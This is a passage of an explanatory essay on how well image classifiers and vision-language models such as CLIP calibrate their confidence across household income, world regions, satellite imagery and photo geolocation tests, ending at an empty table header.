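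| Monthly household income | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| $195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| $694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| $2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

*Mean CLIP score for three versions of the model. Each row covers about a quarter of the photographs.*

In all three versions, scores rise with income up to the third income quartile and then level off. The largest version gives the poorest homes a higher score than the smallest version gives the richest ones, so scores are not comparable between versions.

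CLIP turns the picture and the sentence into two lists of numbers (vectors), and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so a score of 0.233 does not mean that the model is 23% sure. The scores become probabilities only after CLIP multiplies them by a constant (about 100 in the versions OpenAI released) and applies softmax.

The next table uses invented photographs of stoves to show how this affects the 0.023 difference between the smallest version's scores for the richest and poorest quarters.

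| Photograph | Stove | Fireplace | Sink | Chosen label | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: richer home | 0.256 | 0.226 | 0.216 | Stove | 94% |
| B: poorer home | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.193 | Stove | 94% |
| C: poorer home | 0.233 | 0.226 | 0.216 | Stove | 60% |
| D: poorer home | 0.233 | 0.263 | 0.216 | Fireplace | 94% |

The three photographs from poorer homes, B, C and D, all have the same similarity to "stove". In B, every similarity is lower than for the photograph from the richer home by the same amount, and neither the answer nor the confidence changes. In C, the model is still right but much less confident. In D, it is wrong and as confident as it was for the photograph from the richer home. The averages Nwatu and colleagues report are compatible with any mixture of these cases.

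Their second test has a similar limitation. For each topic, they ranked all the photographs by similarity and took as many from the top as there were correct photographs. For toilet paper, this retrieved 86.5% of the correct photographs from the richest quarter and 7.3% of those from the poorest. Across all topics, it retrieved only 13.5% of those from the poorest quarter. But this test compares photographs with each other for a given label, whereas classification chooses between labels for a given photograph. Photograph B would rank below A in a search for stoves, although CLIP classifies both correctly and with equal confidence.

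The labels explain part of the pattern. Under "toilet paper", Dollar Street includes pictures of grass, leaves, newspaper and water, because some households use these instead. A low similarity between the words "toilet paper" and a picture of grass is therefore correct. A follow-up paper, *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), used AI models to identify the object in each picture and compare it with the topic label. On average across topics, 38.25% of the pictures did not match their label.

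They also replaced the names of things with descriptions of their use, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for a bed. This halved the slope of CLIP's similarity scores against income, from 0.004 to 0.002. Combining the name and use in one prompt brought the slope close to zero. The descriptions also narrowed the retrieval gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points per topic for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a newer Google model.

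Descriptions of use alone retrieved fewer correct pictures overall, so some of the narrowing of the gap may come from worse results for richer homes. The combined prompts are better evidence that wording matters, because they clearly improved retrieval for poorer homes and only slightly worsened it for richer ones. If a classifier answers "grass" with 95% confidence and the answer key lists "toilet paper", the result counts as a confident error, as it would for the mislabelled Sudanese dishes.

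### Why recognition fails in poorer homes

Wording does not fully explain why accuracy differs by income. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) gave CLIP the full list of Dollar Street labels and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five. Accuracy dropped by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes.

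To find out why, they had annotators compare each of about 14,000 photographs with three typical pictures of the same kind of object and mark which of 16 factors made it different. They then calculated how much more common each factor was among a model's errors than among the photographs in general. Among photographs from low-income homes, an unusual texture was 2.7 times as common in CLIP's errors, something blocking the view 2.2 times, and darker lighting 1.9 times.

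Annotators marked unusual texture in 10.2% of low-income photographs and 2.0% of high-income ones. Even at 2.7 times the 10.2% rate, it would appear in at most about 28% of the low-income errors, so it can't explain most of them. But texture does seem to cause some errors. A classifier trained to rely less on it correctly classified 29.3% of the low-income photographs with unusual textures, compared with 25.2% for the standard version.

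These causes might affect confidence differently. A dark or partly blocked picture lacks information, so a classifier might spread its probability over several labels. An unusual texture can mislead the classifier even when the picture is clear. For example, it might label a sofa with a woven cover "blanket" with high confidence. Texture was a factor in errors on African sofas at about eight times its usual rate. Gustafson and colleagues analysed accuracy rather than confidence, so the difference in confidence is only a hypothesis.

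The researchers found almost no correlation between accuracy and image resolution, and only weak correlations, of at most 0.22, between accuracy and the number of training images of each type of object. Unfamiliarity could still be a cause, because a training set may contain thousands of images of stoves but hardly any of open cooking fires, and the count for stoves would still be high.

Annotators also disagreed with the label on 18.1% of these photographs. When a second group reviewed the disputed photographs, people from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere rejected it 46.8% of the time. Regional differences in naming therefore explain little of the disagreement. Around 9% of all the photographs may have labels that local people would consider wrong.

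Income is also hard to separate from geography in these data. More than half of the low-income photographs come from Africa and none come from Europe, so comparing rich and poor homes partly means comparing continents.

### Whether better models narrow the gap

Studies of this question appear to disagree, partly because some measure the difference in percentage points and others measure relative improvement. If a new model raises accuracy from 40% to 60% on photographs from rich homes and from 20% to 32% on those from poor homes, the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 28. But the relative improvement is larger for the poor homes, at 60% compared with 50%.

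*Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) reports a difference of about 25 points between high-income and low-income homes. Models trained on unlabelled pictures did better than a standard ImageNet classifier in every income group, with the largest relative improvement in the poorest. Because pictures from the same home look alike, the researchers averaged the results for each household before comparing groups. The low-income sample was therefore only 62 households, far smaller than the number of photographs suggests.

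*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) found that as models improved on ImageNet, their accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for images from Europe as for images from Africa. The accuracy gap between regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

More training data has helped a little. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained CLIP-style models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They report that more data reduced differences in error between groups. But their largest model's overall error rate on Dollar Street fell only from 50.0% with 1 billion pairs to 48.6% with 10 billion and 47.4% with 100 billion.

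*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) presents a score of the same name that predicts how well a classifier will do on new kinds of pictures. Using only pictures from the original source, the score measures how much more alike a model's outputs are for two pictures of the same thing than for two pictures of different things. Across 27 ImageNet models, it had a rank correlation of 0.940 with accuracy on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs.

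Higher-scoring models also tended to have a larger percentage-point gap between high-income and low-income homes (a correlation of 0.752). The relative gap tended to be smaller (−0.378), but with 27 models this correlation just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Mahbub and Biswas conclude that better models help all groups without closing the disparity, though some relative narrowing remains plausible.

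The test also covers only households with monthly incomes from $210 to $1,841, a range that excludes the poorest and richest quarters of the photographs that Nwatu and colleagues used. The result therefore provides little evidence about the homes where CLIP performed worst.

The tracking gap depends on the difference in percentage points. In the example above, if each model is equally confident on photographs from rich and poor homes, the tracking gap grows from 20 points to 28, even though the new model is more accurate everywhere. Goyal and colleagues argue that audits should take confidence into account, because a system can send an uncertain answer to a person for checking but will act on a confident mistake. They applied confidence thresholds to photographs of people, but on Dollar Street they counted only whether the right label was among the top five.

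## Image classifiers on shifted data, from CLIP to satellite images

Most studies based on Dollar Street have not measured confidence, but researchers who study distribution shift routinely do. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it is later used on, such as wedding photographs from a country that was rare in training. Most of the tests below use other kinds of shifted data, such as sketches, blurred photographs and satellite images from later years. They show how confidence can behave when accuracy drops, but none covers cultural scenes.

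### Temperature scaling

The usual way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling. A developer divides all of the model's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

confidence = max_i exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together and lower confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. The highest-scoring label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The developer chooses the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable overall on a set of labelled images from outside the training set.

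Suppose a classifier with three labels gives every familiar image scores of 5, 2 and 2. Its confidence is 91%, but only 75% of its answers are right. On unfamiliar images, the scores are 4.5, 2 and 2. The chosen label's lead is only slightly smaller, but accuracy drops to 50%.

| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| Confidence without scaling (T = 1) | 91% | 86% |
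| Confidence with T fitted on familiar images (T = 1.67) | 75% | 69% |
| Confidence with T fitted on unfamiliar images (T = 3.61) | 53% | 50% |

Fitting the temperature on familiar images removes the overconfidence there. On unfamiliar images, it lowers the overconfidence gap from 36 points to 19, but the tracking gap only falls from 20 points to 19. Fitting the temperature on unfamiliar images is no better as a general solution, because it makes the model about 22 points underconfident on familiar ones.

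For one temperature to suit both groups, the chosen label's lead on unfamiliar images would have to shrink from 3 to about 1.2, not just to 2.5. Temperature scaling can't create that difference because it divides every image's scores by the same number. The same limit applies to the invented stove photographs from the previous section. CLIP was right about photograph A and wrong about photograph D, with 94% confidence in both, and any temperature would leave those confidences nearly equal.

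### Calibration as the shift grows

Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2019 with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They compared several calibration methods and found that calibration got worse as the data shifted further from the training data. The best method was a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) summarise the 2019 finding that temperature scaling works on data like the training data but frequently fails under even moderate shift.

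*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers on small photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, at severity levels up to 5. With one method, accuracy fell from 80.4% at level 3 to 66.6% at level 5, while mean confidence fell less than half as much, from 84.2% to 78.3%, so the classifier became more overconfident.

Low accuracy does not always come with overconfidence. At level 5, a standard network had 68.9% accuracy and 90.6% mean confidence, while a method that averages the predictions of several slightly different versions of one network had 69.6% accuracy and 70.8% confidence.

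In 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues reported more hopeful results in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Newer designs lost less of their calibration under shift than older ones, and CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy when it classified images without extra training for the task, which researchers call zero-shot use.

### One temperature for several shifts

CLIP's good calibration suggested that a developer might be able to correct the model's confidence once and then use it on many kinds of images. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, tested this with 35 models, most of them versions of CLIP. They fitted the temperature on half of ImageNet's validation photographs, then measured ECE on the other half and on shifted sets, including sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds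 of objects.

Without temperature scaling, the vision-language models were not consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained on ImageNet. With scaling, their average ECE fell to 5 points, while the ImageNet classifiers' average rose to 15. Much as in the worked example, a temperature that suited the ImageNet classifiers on ordinary photographs did not suit them on the shifted images. For CLIP and similar models, a single temperature worked fairly well on both.

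The researchers then made the calibration images less and less like the test images:

- They used different labels. Fitting the temperature on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with only ten labels, still lowered the error on ImageNet sketches and renditions.
- They used broader or narrower labels, such as "bag" in calibration and "backpack" in the test. This worked slightly less well than using the same level for both.
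- They used fewer images. The error stopped falling after 40 to 50 images, even in a test with 1,000 labels, most of which had no calibration image at all.
- They used synthetic images. GPT-3 wrote descriptions of each type of object, and an image generator turned them into pictures. With one picture per detailed label, the average ECE on sketches fell from 17 points to 7.

These results make sense because the method estimates only one number, the temperature, which isn't specific to any label and so doesn't require an example of each. If the finding holds for cultural photographs, a developer could correct CLIP's overall confidence on Indonesian wedding pictures with about 50 labelled examples, and might not need any if an existing temperature carries over as well as it did to sketches.

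### Limits of the CLIP result

Calibration error stayed large under some shifts. On sketches from Living17, a group of animal categories, ECE was still 12 points after calibration with synthetic images, down from 22. Tu and colleagues also report that a model's mean confidence differed from its accuracy on this set by 11.5 points on average. Since this is almost as large as the ECE, a typical model's calibration errors must mostly go in the same direction. But both figures leave out the sign, so they don't show whether the models were overconfident.

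The choice of calibration images also mattered. The distance between the calibration and test sets in a neural network's internal representation correlated only weakly with the remaining calibration error. Combining this distance with the similarity of the two sets' labels predicted the error better. Cultural photographs may differ from ImageNet in both ways, because the garments look different and their names are far more specific than "gown" or "cloak".

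After calibration on different labels, mean confidence and accuracy had a correlation above 0.90 across models. More accurate models tended to have higher confidence on the same test set, which helps a developer choose between them. The correlation doesn't show that any one model becomes less confident on photographs from the countries where it is less accurate.

The test images included newly collected photographs of ImageNet objects, sketches, paintings, artistic renditions and household objects in unusual positions. A temperature fitted on ImageNet also helped on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. None of the shifts was cultural, and no test compared countries or income groups.

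The kind of shift may matter a great deal. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and captions from the web, where sketches, paintings and product photographs are common. A sketch of a dog differs from ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP may have trained on many similar sketches. That could be why the temperature carried over for CLIP and not for classifiers trained mainly on ImageNet. Culturally unfamiliar images were rare in the web data too, so CLIP would not have this advantage on them. This explanation is untested, but it is a good reason not to assume the result extends to photographs of Acehnese weddings.

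### The effect of training data

A wider comparison supports the idea that CLIP's calibration depends on its training data. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested 84 versions of CLIP in zero-shot use, 44 trained further on ImageNet, and 127 other ImageNet classifiers. Versions trained on OpenAI's original collection formed a separate group from those trained on LAION, a public collection of web images. Even among versions trained on parts of LAION, models with similar accuracy could differ in calibration.

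CLIP models trained on an 80-million-image subset of LAION were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. The researchers point out that earlier praise for CLIP's calibration was based mainly on models trained on OpenAI's dataset. The claim that CLIP is well calibrated therefore applies only to some versions.

Further training on ImageNet made CLIP more accurate but increased its calibration error on every test set. Careful filtering of the training data improved accuracy without improving calibration. A developer who adapts CLIP to a new country by training it on local photographs may therefore get more right answers but less reliable confidence, and would need to measure both accuracy and calibration.

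Temperature scaling again worked well for zero-shot models. Fitting the temperature on ImageNet photographs also reduced their calibration error on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Other models did not improve in this way. But the calibration tests all used variants of ImageNet and similar object sets, so they don't show whether training on more images from Africa or South America would improve calibration on images from those regions. The differences between training collections make that plausible.

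### Satellite images by region

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use instead of artificial noise. One of them, FMoW-WILDS (Functional Map of the World), allows a direct comparison between parts of the world. The classifier assigns each satellite image to one of 62 types of building or land use. The full FMoW dataset covers more than 200 countries.

The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. Researchers also score the test images separately for Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. All five regions appear in the training images, so none is completely new to the model.

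In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) used FMoW to test whether better calibration in each region would also improve accuracy. In their medical example, a model gives a group of patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital but 95% in another. The model is calibrated on average, but it may be relying on a feature whose link to illness differs between the two hospitals. They proved that, in a simplified linear setting, a model calibrated in enough different environments cannot rely on such features.

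They then added a penalty for calibration errors in each training environment. On FMoW, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. A simpler correction, which adjusted a trained model's outputs to limit the largest error in any one environment, reached 37.2%. A correction that pooled all the environments reached only 33.1%. Pooling allows errors in different regions to cancel, which is also a weakness of using a single temperature. These FMoW results are accuracies, so they don't show how confident the models were in each region.

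Seligmann and colleagues measured both. Their signed version of ECE is accuracy minus confidence, so readers can calculate mean confidence from their results. The table compares the region where each model was least accurate with all five regions combined. For comparison, the first row shows a different WILDS test, in which the model identifies animals in pictures from automatic cameras.

| Model and comparison | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Tracking gap |
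|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, standard network: familiar camera locations, then new ones | 81.3, then 70.8 | 91.7, then 84.8 | +10.4, then +14.0 | +3.6 |
| Satellite images, standard network: all regions, then the worst | 51.8, then 31.0 | 87.1, then 83.6 | +35.3, then +52.6 | +17.3 |
| Satellite images, ensemble: all regions, then the worst | 56.9, then 34.2 | 69.7, then 61.3 | +12.8, then +27.1 | +14.3 |
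| Satellite images, ensemble with Laplace method: all regions, then the worst | 51.7, then 30.1 | 49.7, then 42.4 | −2.0, then +12.3 | +14.3 |

*Accuracy and confidence in percent, gaps in points.*

In the worst region, the standard network's accuracy is 20.8 points lower than its overall accuracy, but its confidence is only 3.5 points lower, about a sixth of the drop there should be. The difference between the worst region and the others is larger than this comparison shows, because the overall figures include the worst region. The network is also overconfident by 35 points across all regions, so most of its overconfidence in the worst region is not specific to that region.

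The ensemble does better than the standard network because it is less confident everywhere and its confidence drops by over a third of the amount it should. But its tracking gap is still 14.3 points, only 3 points smaller than the standard network's.

The last row closely resembles the temperature example, but with real data. The Laplace method adds an estimate of how uncertain each network's final layer is. The resulting ensemble is almost perfectly calibrated on average across the world but 12 points overconfident in the region where it is least accurate, so a developer who checked only the global average would miss the problem. (The paper's text gives the 12-point figure without the minus sign that marks overconfidence in its table, but reading it as underconfidence would put mean confidence in the region at an implausible 18%.)

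In the animal test, by contrast, the standard network's confidence fell about two-thirds as much as it should have. The same kind of model's confidence can therefore adjust fairly well to one real shift and badly to another, so results for sketches or new camera locations can't replace a comparison between countries.

### Wealth estimates in unfamiliar countries

PovertyMap, another WILDS dataset, comes closer to testing models on unfamiliar places because it leaves whole countries out of training. The model estimates the wealth of an area in Africa from a satellite image. In Wald and colleagues' version, the training images come from 13 countries and the test images from five others.

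The model predicts a number, so it gives a range of likely values instead of the probability of a label. For a calibrated model, 80% of the true values fall inside its 80% ranges. Seligmann and colleagues compared the expected and actual shares for ranges of many sizes and averaged the differences. On average, a standard network's ranges contained the true value 34.8 percentage points less often than they should in familiar countries and 38.2 points less often in new ones.

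The standard network's confidence did not change in unfamiliar countries because the researchers had fixed its uncertainty at a standard deviation of 0.1 for every image. Its typical error was about 0.42 in familiar countries and 0.52 in new ones, so its uncertainty ranges were far too narrow in both. Because the uncertainty was fixed, the result is little evidence of whether a network can recognise that a place is unfamiliar.

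An ensemble is a fairer test because its ranges widen when its networks disagree. Its shortfall was smaller but still grew, from 22.8 points in familiar countries to 28.3 in new ones. Disagreement between the networks widened the ranges enough to cover only part of the extra error.

### Calibration without images from the new setting

Developers often don't know what kinds of images their users will have. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to improve calibration without any images from the new setting. Their comparisons with standard training also show how much temperature scaling can improve calibration.

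On FMoW, a standard network had 52.3% accuracy and an ECE of 41.9 points. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 5.7 points, so most of the overconfidence on the test set as a whole was easy to remove. But that figure is an average over all regions. The ensemble with the Laplace method had a similar overall ECE, 5.9 points, and was still 12 points overconfident in its worst region.

The figure also depends on the images used to fit the temperature. FMoW comes with one validation set from the training years and another from 2013 to 2016. A temperature fitted on the later set would already reflect part of the change over time.

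Temperature scaling left more error on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four visual styles. The researchers tested on each style in turn after training on the other three.

| Standard training on Office-Home | Familiar styles | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 34.2% |
| ECE without scaling | 18.6 | 36.5 |
| ECE with temperature scaling | 3.1 | 15.1 |

As in the worked example, scaling nearly removes the error on familiar styles but leaves a substantial one on the new style. In another test, on small photographs with added corruptions, scaling raised the ECE from 25.8 points to 36.2. This could happen if the network was underconfident on clean images, so that the correction used a temperature below 1 and made it more confident on all images, including corrupted ones.

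Zhang and colleagues' own method changes how the network is trained. They reason that networks often rely on fine visual detail, which can change from one setting to another and lead to confident mistakes, so they remove some of it from a share of the training images, much as strong JPEG compression does. Too much of this makes the network underconfident on ordinary images. To prevent that, they compare each training step with the step that would improve calibration on the original images, and if the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part.

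On the new Office-Home style, this reduced ECE from 36.5 points to 20.4, with almost the same accuracy. But after temperature scaling, the advantage over standard training was only about 1 point (13.9 compared with 15.1). Most of the gain came from correcting the overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling can also do.

The approach is attractive for household photographs because an unusual texture was more common among CLIP's errors in poorer homes. It might be less suitable for clothing. Weave or embroidery may be what distinguishes Acehnese dress from Minangkabau dress, and a network that learned to ignore these details could be worse at telling the two apart.

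### Satellite models and cloud

Newer satellite models, called geospatial foundation models, resemble CLIP more closely than the FMoW classifiers do. They learn from large collections of satellite or aerial images, and developers then adapt them to many tasks. In an August 2026 study, Lehmann and colleagues compared 16 image encoders, including geospatial models and general ones trained on ordinary photographs. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it.

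The researchers simulated all of the distribution shifts in this study by adding cloud and other atmospheric or sensor effects to the test images at increasing levels of severity. They did not test a change of region, which they describe as a larger kind of shift, so the results concern degraded views of the same places.

Geospatial and general encoders had similar accuracy and calibration on clean images, but the geospatial ones became more overconfident under every type of corruption. On two datasets where all the encoders received ordinary colour images, average ECE on clean images was about 2 points for both groups. At the third level of cloud, average ECE rose to 44 points for the geospatial encoders and 25 for the general ones.

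The researchers link this to how little the geospatial encoders' internal descriptions of an image changed when the image was corrupted. These encoders lost as much useful information as the others, but their output stayed closer to what it had been for the clear image, and a classifier that receives nearly the same input will give nearly the same confidence.

Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles counteracted the problem. A more elaborate method, a Gaussian process, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The temperature example involved the same trade-off, since the value that suited unfamiliar images made confidence unreliable on familiar ones. At the highest level of cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet confidence was so high that a rule to withhold uncertain answers would have withheld almost none.

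The satellite models remained confident when cloud hid information in the image. Darkness and obstructions hide information in a similar way, so this result weakens the hope that a classifier will become less certain about household photographs with those problems. The results also show that training on a large, relevant collection doesn't guarantee good calibration. The geospatial models were trained on far more satellite images than the general encoders were, but their confidence was less reliable.

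### From satellite images to cultural scenes

FMoW is useful evidence about unfamiliar places because it lets researchers compare regions using the same model and the same 62 labels, and the published results show the direction of the calibration error. Buildings and settlements also differ between regions for partly cultural reasons, such as local materials and ways of using land. The results show that a classifier's confidence can stay almost unchanged in a region where its accuracy is far lower, even when its training data included that region.

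Regional accuracy figures don't show that unfamiliarity caused the lower accuracy. The region with the lowest accuracy may have fewer training images, but it may also have less distinctive buildings, lower-quality images or a harder mix of land uses. A region as large as Asia or the Americas contains many countries, so its average may hide large differences between them.

Classifying satellite images is also a narrower task than answering most cultural questions. A satellite classifier has to recognise a type of building from above, while a model that answers questions about a wedding has to recognise the clothes and know where people wear them. In the MMA-ASIA test, recognition explained only a small part of the differences between countries. Tests on satellite images cannot measure how confident a model is when it sees a garment clearly but knows little about its origin. The images also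 lack the flags and famous landmarks that led models to the wrong country in the tests with altered photographs.

The FMoW classifiers also differ from the models people use to ask about photographs. They learned a fixed set of labels from about 77,000 images, whereas CLIP and chat models learned from enormous web collections. CLIP's better results on sketches suggest that broad training can help confidence follow accuracy, but results from the geospatial models show that broad training doesn't always help.

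Researchers could test this more directly with CLIP by fitting one temperature on ImageNet photographs, applying it to Dollar Street, and comparing mean confidence with accuracy for each country and income group. This simple test would show whether the temperature that works for sketches also works for household photographs from countries such as Burundi.

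## Guessing where a photograph was taken

In geolocation tests, chat models try to work out where an ordinary photograph was taken, using pictures from the ground instead of satellite images. Researchers can check each answer against the camera's coordinates, which avoids disputed answer keys like the one that listed khachapuri as Sudanese. The photographs can come from almost any country, and several studies record the models' confidence as well as their answers.

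### Accuracy by region

In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used their test, IMAGEO-Bench, to evaluate ten models on 6,152 street photographs from 123 countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 92.4% of the photographs, and the weakest model, Llama 3.2 11B, did so for 66.7%. Accuracy was high for the United States, Australia and Western Europe and lower for countries that probably supply fewer training images.

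The test provides little evidence about Africa because only 148 of its photographs (2.4%) were taken there, compared with 52.0% in Europe. The researchers calculated accuracy only for countries with more than 20 photographs, so at most seven African countries could have qualified.

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap on a test called EarthWhere. Part of the test uses 310 pictures from online videos in which people explain how they worked out a location. Models scored 42.7% better on pictures from YouTube, which mostly show Europe and America, than on those from the Chinese site Bilibili, which mostly show China. The researchers call this regional bias, but the Bilibili puzzles may be harder, as the Chinese team's questions probably were in MMA-ASIA.

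*GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other studies with similar results. FairLocator, a 2025 test by Jingyuan Huang and colleagues, found that models favour rich and densely populated regions and name well-known cities too often, much as they default to well-known countries in questions about food and customs. The other study found that models were much less accurate on African images and that their guesses shifted towards richer countries.

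### Calibration across 80 countries

Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) collected 1,455 photographs from 80 countries for *TimeSpot*, avoiding landmarks and scenes full of text. Models had to name the country and continent, along with details such as the season and time of day. The researchers published calibration errors for four models.

| Model | Country accuracy | ECE for continent | ECE for country |
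|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3% | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.1% | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 58.3% | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 53.5% | 9.8 | 14.2 |

*ECE in percentage points.*

All four models were worse calibrated when guessing countries than when guessing continents. GPT-4o mini was the least accurate at naming countries but had the second-lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Wasi and colleagues report that the models were systematically overconfident, though ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

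The description of the calibration measures doesn't specify whether these figures are for token confidence or stated confidence. Token confidence seems more likely, because the published prompt requires models to answer every item "regardless of certainty" and to write nothing but the answers.

The test also has no photographs from Africa or Oceania. Of its 1,455 photographs, 529 are from Asia, 430 from Europe, 326 from North America and 170 from South America. Gemini's ECE of 5.4 points is a good result for the countries in the test, but it doesn't show how well calibrated Gemini is on African photographs, which Basu and colleagues found to be especially rare in English-captioned data.

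A single ECE for all countries can hide large differences between them, even on the continents the test covers. Llama 3.2 90B named the right country for 92% of the 196 American photographs and 47% of the rest. The next table gives two invented patterns of confidence that would each produce the model's actual ECE.

| Invented pattern | Confidence on American photographs (92% right) | Confidence on other photographs (47% right) | ECE | Tracking gap |
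|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same confidence everywhere | 68% | 68% | 14.2 | +45 |
| More confidence on American photographs | 100% | 63% | 14.2 | +8 |

In the first pattern, the model's confidence does not vary by country, so it is too low for American photographs and about 20 points too high for the rest. In the second, confidence is lower for non-American photographs, by most of the amount it should be. Either pattern could produce the published ECE.

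### Comparing confidence between models

Li and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the highest ratings of the ten models and OpenAI's o3 the lowest. Gemini was also the most accurate on the street photographs, identifying the right city in 44.1% of them, but o3 came second with 42.0%. On a smaller set of photographs the researchers had collected privately, o3 was slightly more accurate than Gemini, at 60.8% compared with 58.7%.

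Ranking the models by stated confidence would put o3 below Llama 3.2 11B, which identified the right city for only 24.0% of the street photographs. Differences in confidence between models may reflect how each one uses the confidence scale more than how accurate it is.

Ratings from a single model were more informative. For o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, higher confidence generally went with better accuracy. In the published examples, o3 rated its confidence 2 when it mistook a path in Luxembourg for one in Germany, and 3 when it correctly placed a market street in Paris. But it rated its confidence 4 when it placed Philadelphia City Hall in Honolulu, even though its written reasoning had correctly identified the building.

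A five-point scale also makes it impossible to calculate an overconfidence gap, since nobody knows whether a 4 means 70% or 90%. The prompt may have raised the ratings too, because it included a sample answer about the Empire State Building with a confidence of 5.

### Neighbouring countries that look alike

Southeast Asia is a good place to look for confident mistakes because many of its streets look similar across countries. In *GeoSEAN*, Syukron, Ekaputra and Widhianingsih (2026) built a classifier that chooses among 11 countries in the region. They kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained a small network on its output. The classifier reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for CLIP without extra training.

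Most of the correct answers had a classifier confidence above 0.9. The wrong answers were spread over lower and middle values, but some were between 0.8 and 0.9 and a few were above 0.9. Confidence therefore helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest treating answers below about 0.9 with caution, but warn that some mistakes would score higher than that.

The most common confusions were between countries with similar scenery. The classifier labelled 11% of Malaysian photographs as Singapore, 10% of Cambodian ones as Thailand and 9% of Indonesian ones as Thailand. Syukron and colleagues attribute the confident mistakes to similarities such as shopfronts, roadside plants and motorcycles. This is plausible, but they don't report confidence for each pair of countries. The classifier might have labelled the Malaysian photographs as Singapore with high confidence, or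 it might have given the two countries similar probabilities.

The way the researchers collected the photographs could also have made the classifier more confident. They gathered pictures from a geography game, Google Images and street-level imagery, but the street-level pictures came from only five of the countries: Myanmar, Laos, Vietnam, Brunei and Timor-Leste. If these pictures have a recognisable style, the classifier could rule out the other six countries without knowing anything about the place. Accuracy was above 90% for Brunei and Timor-Leste, which is encouraging for countries with few photographs online, but this shortcut may explain part of that success.

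### Checking a claimed location

A delivery company might ask a driver for a photograph to prove that a parcel reached the right address. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, tested whether models could check this kind of evidence. They showed five models a street photograph and the name of a place, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the photograph was taken within 150 metres of that place, along with a confidence between 0 and 1.

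The test used 100 photographs from 90 sites in 30 cities. For the false claims, the researchers named real places between 150 metres and 6 kilometres away. Where possible, they matched these to the true places by how often people mention them when saying where they are. The matching was meant to stop a model from rejecting a claim by the type of place alone, for example because the claim names a famous museum and the photograph doesn't show one.

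Accuracy would be a misleading score here, because a model that always said no would get every false claim right. Zhang and Wang instead used a measure called d′ (d-prime), which compares how often a model accepts true and false claims:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims the model accepts and F is the share of false ones. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the model accepts true and false claims at the same rate, whatever that rate is.

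The five models together accepted 69.9% of true claims and 37.7% of false ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished true claims from false ones, was 0.33 when the claimed place was 150 to 300 metres from the true location, so they accepted about 58% of those false claims. No model reached a d′ of 1 at this distance, the shortest tested. The combined d′ rose to 1.20 at 3 to 6 kilometres, where the models accepted about 25% of false claims.

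The models did use the photographs. Acceptance of claims fell to 5.0% when the researchers swapped in a picture from another continent, and to zero when they used a plain gray image. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted more of the wrong-continent claims than the other models did, at 18.1%.

Many of the mistakes at short distances are understandable, since a street photograph often contains nothing that could distinguish a place 100 metres away from one 200 metres away. A model should report low confidence in such cases, but most of them did not.

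| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Median confidence when accepting a false claim | False acceptances at 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
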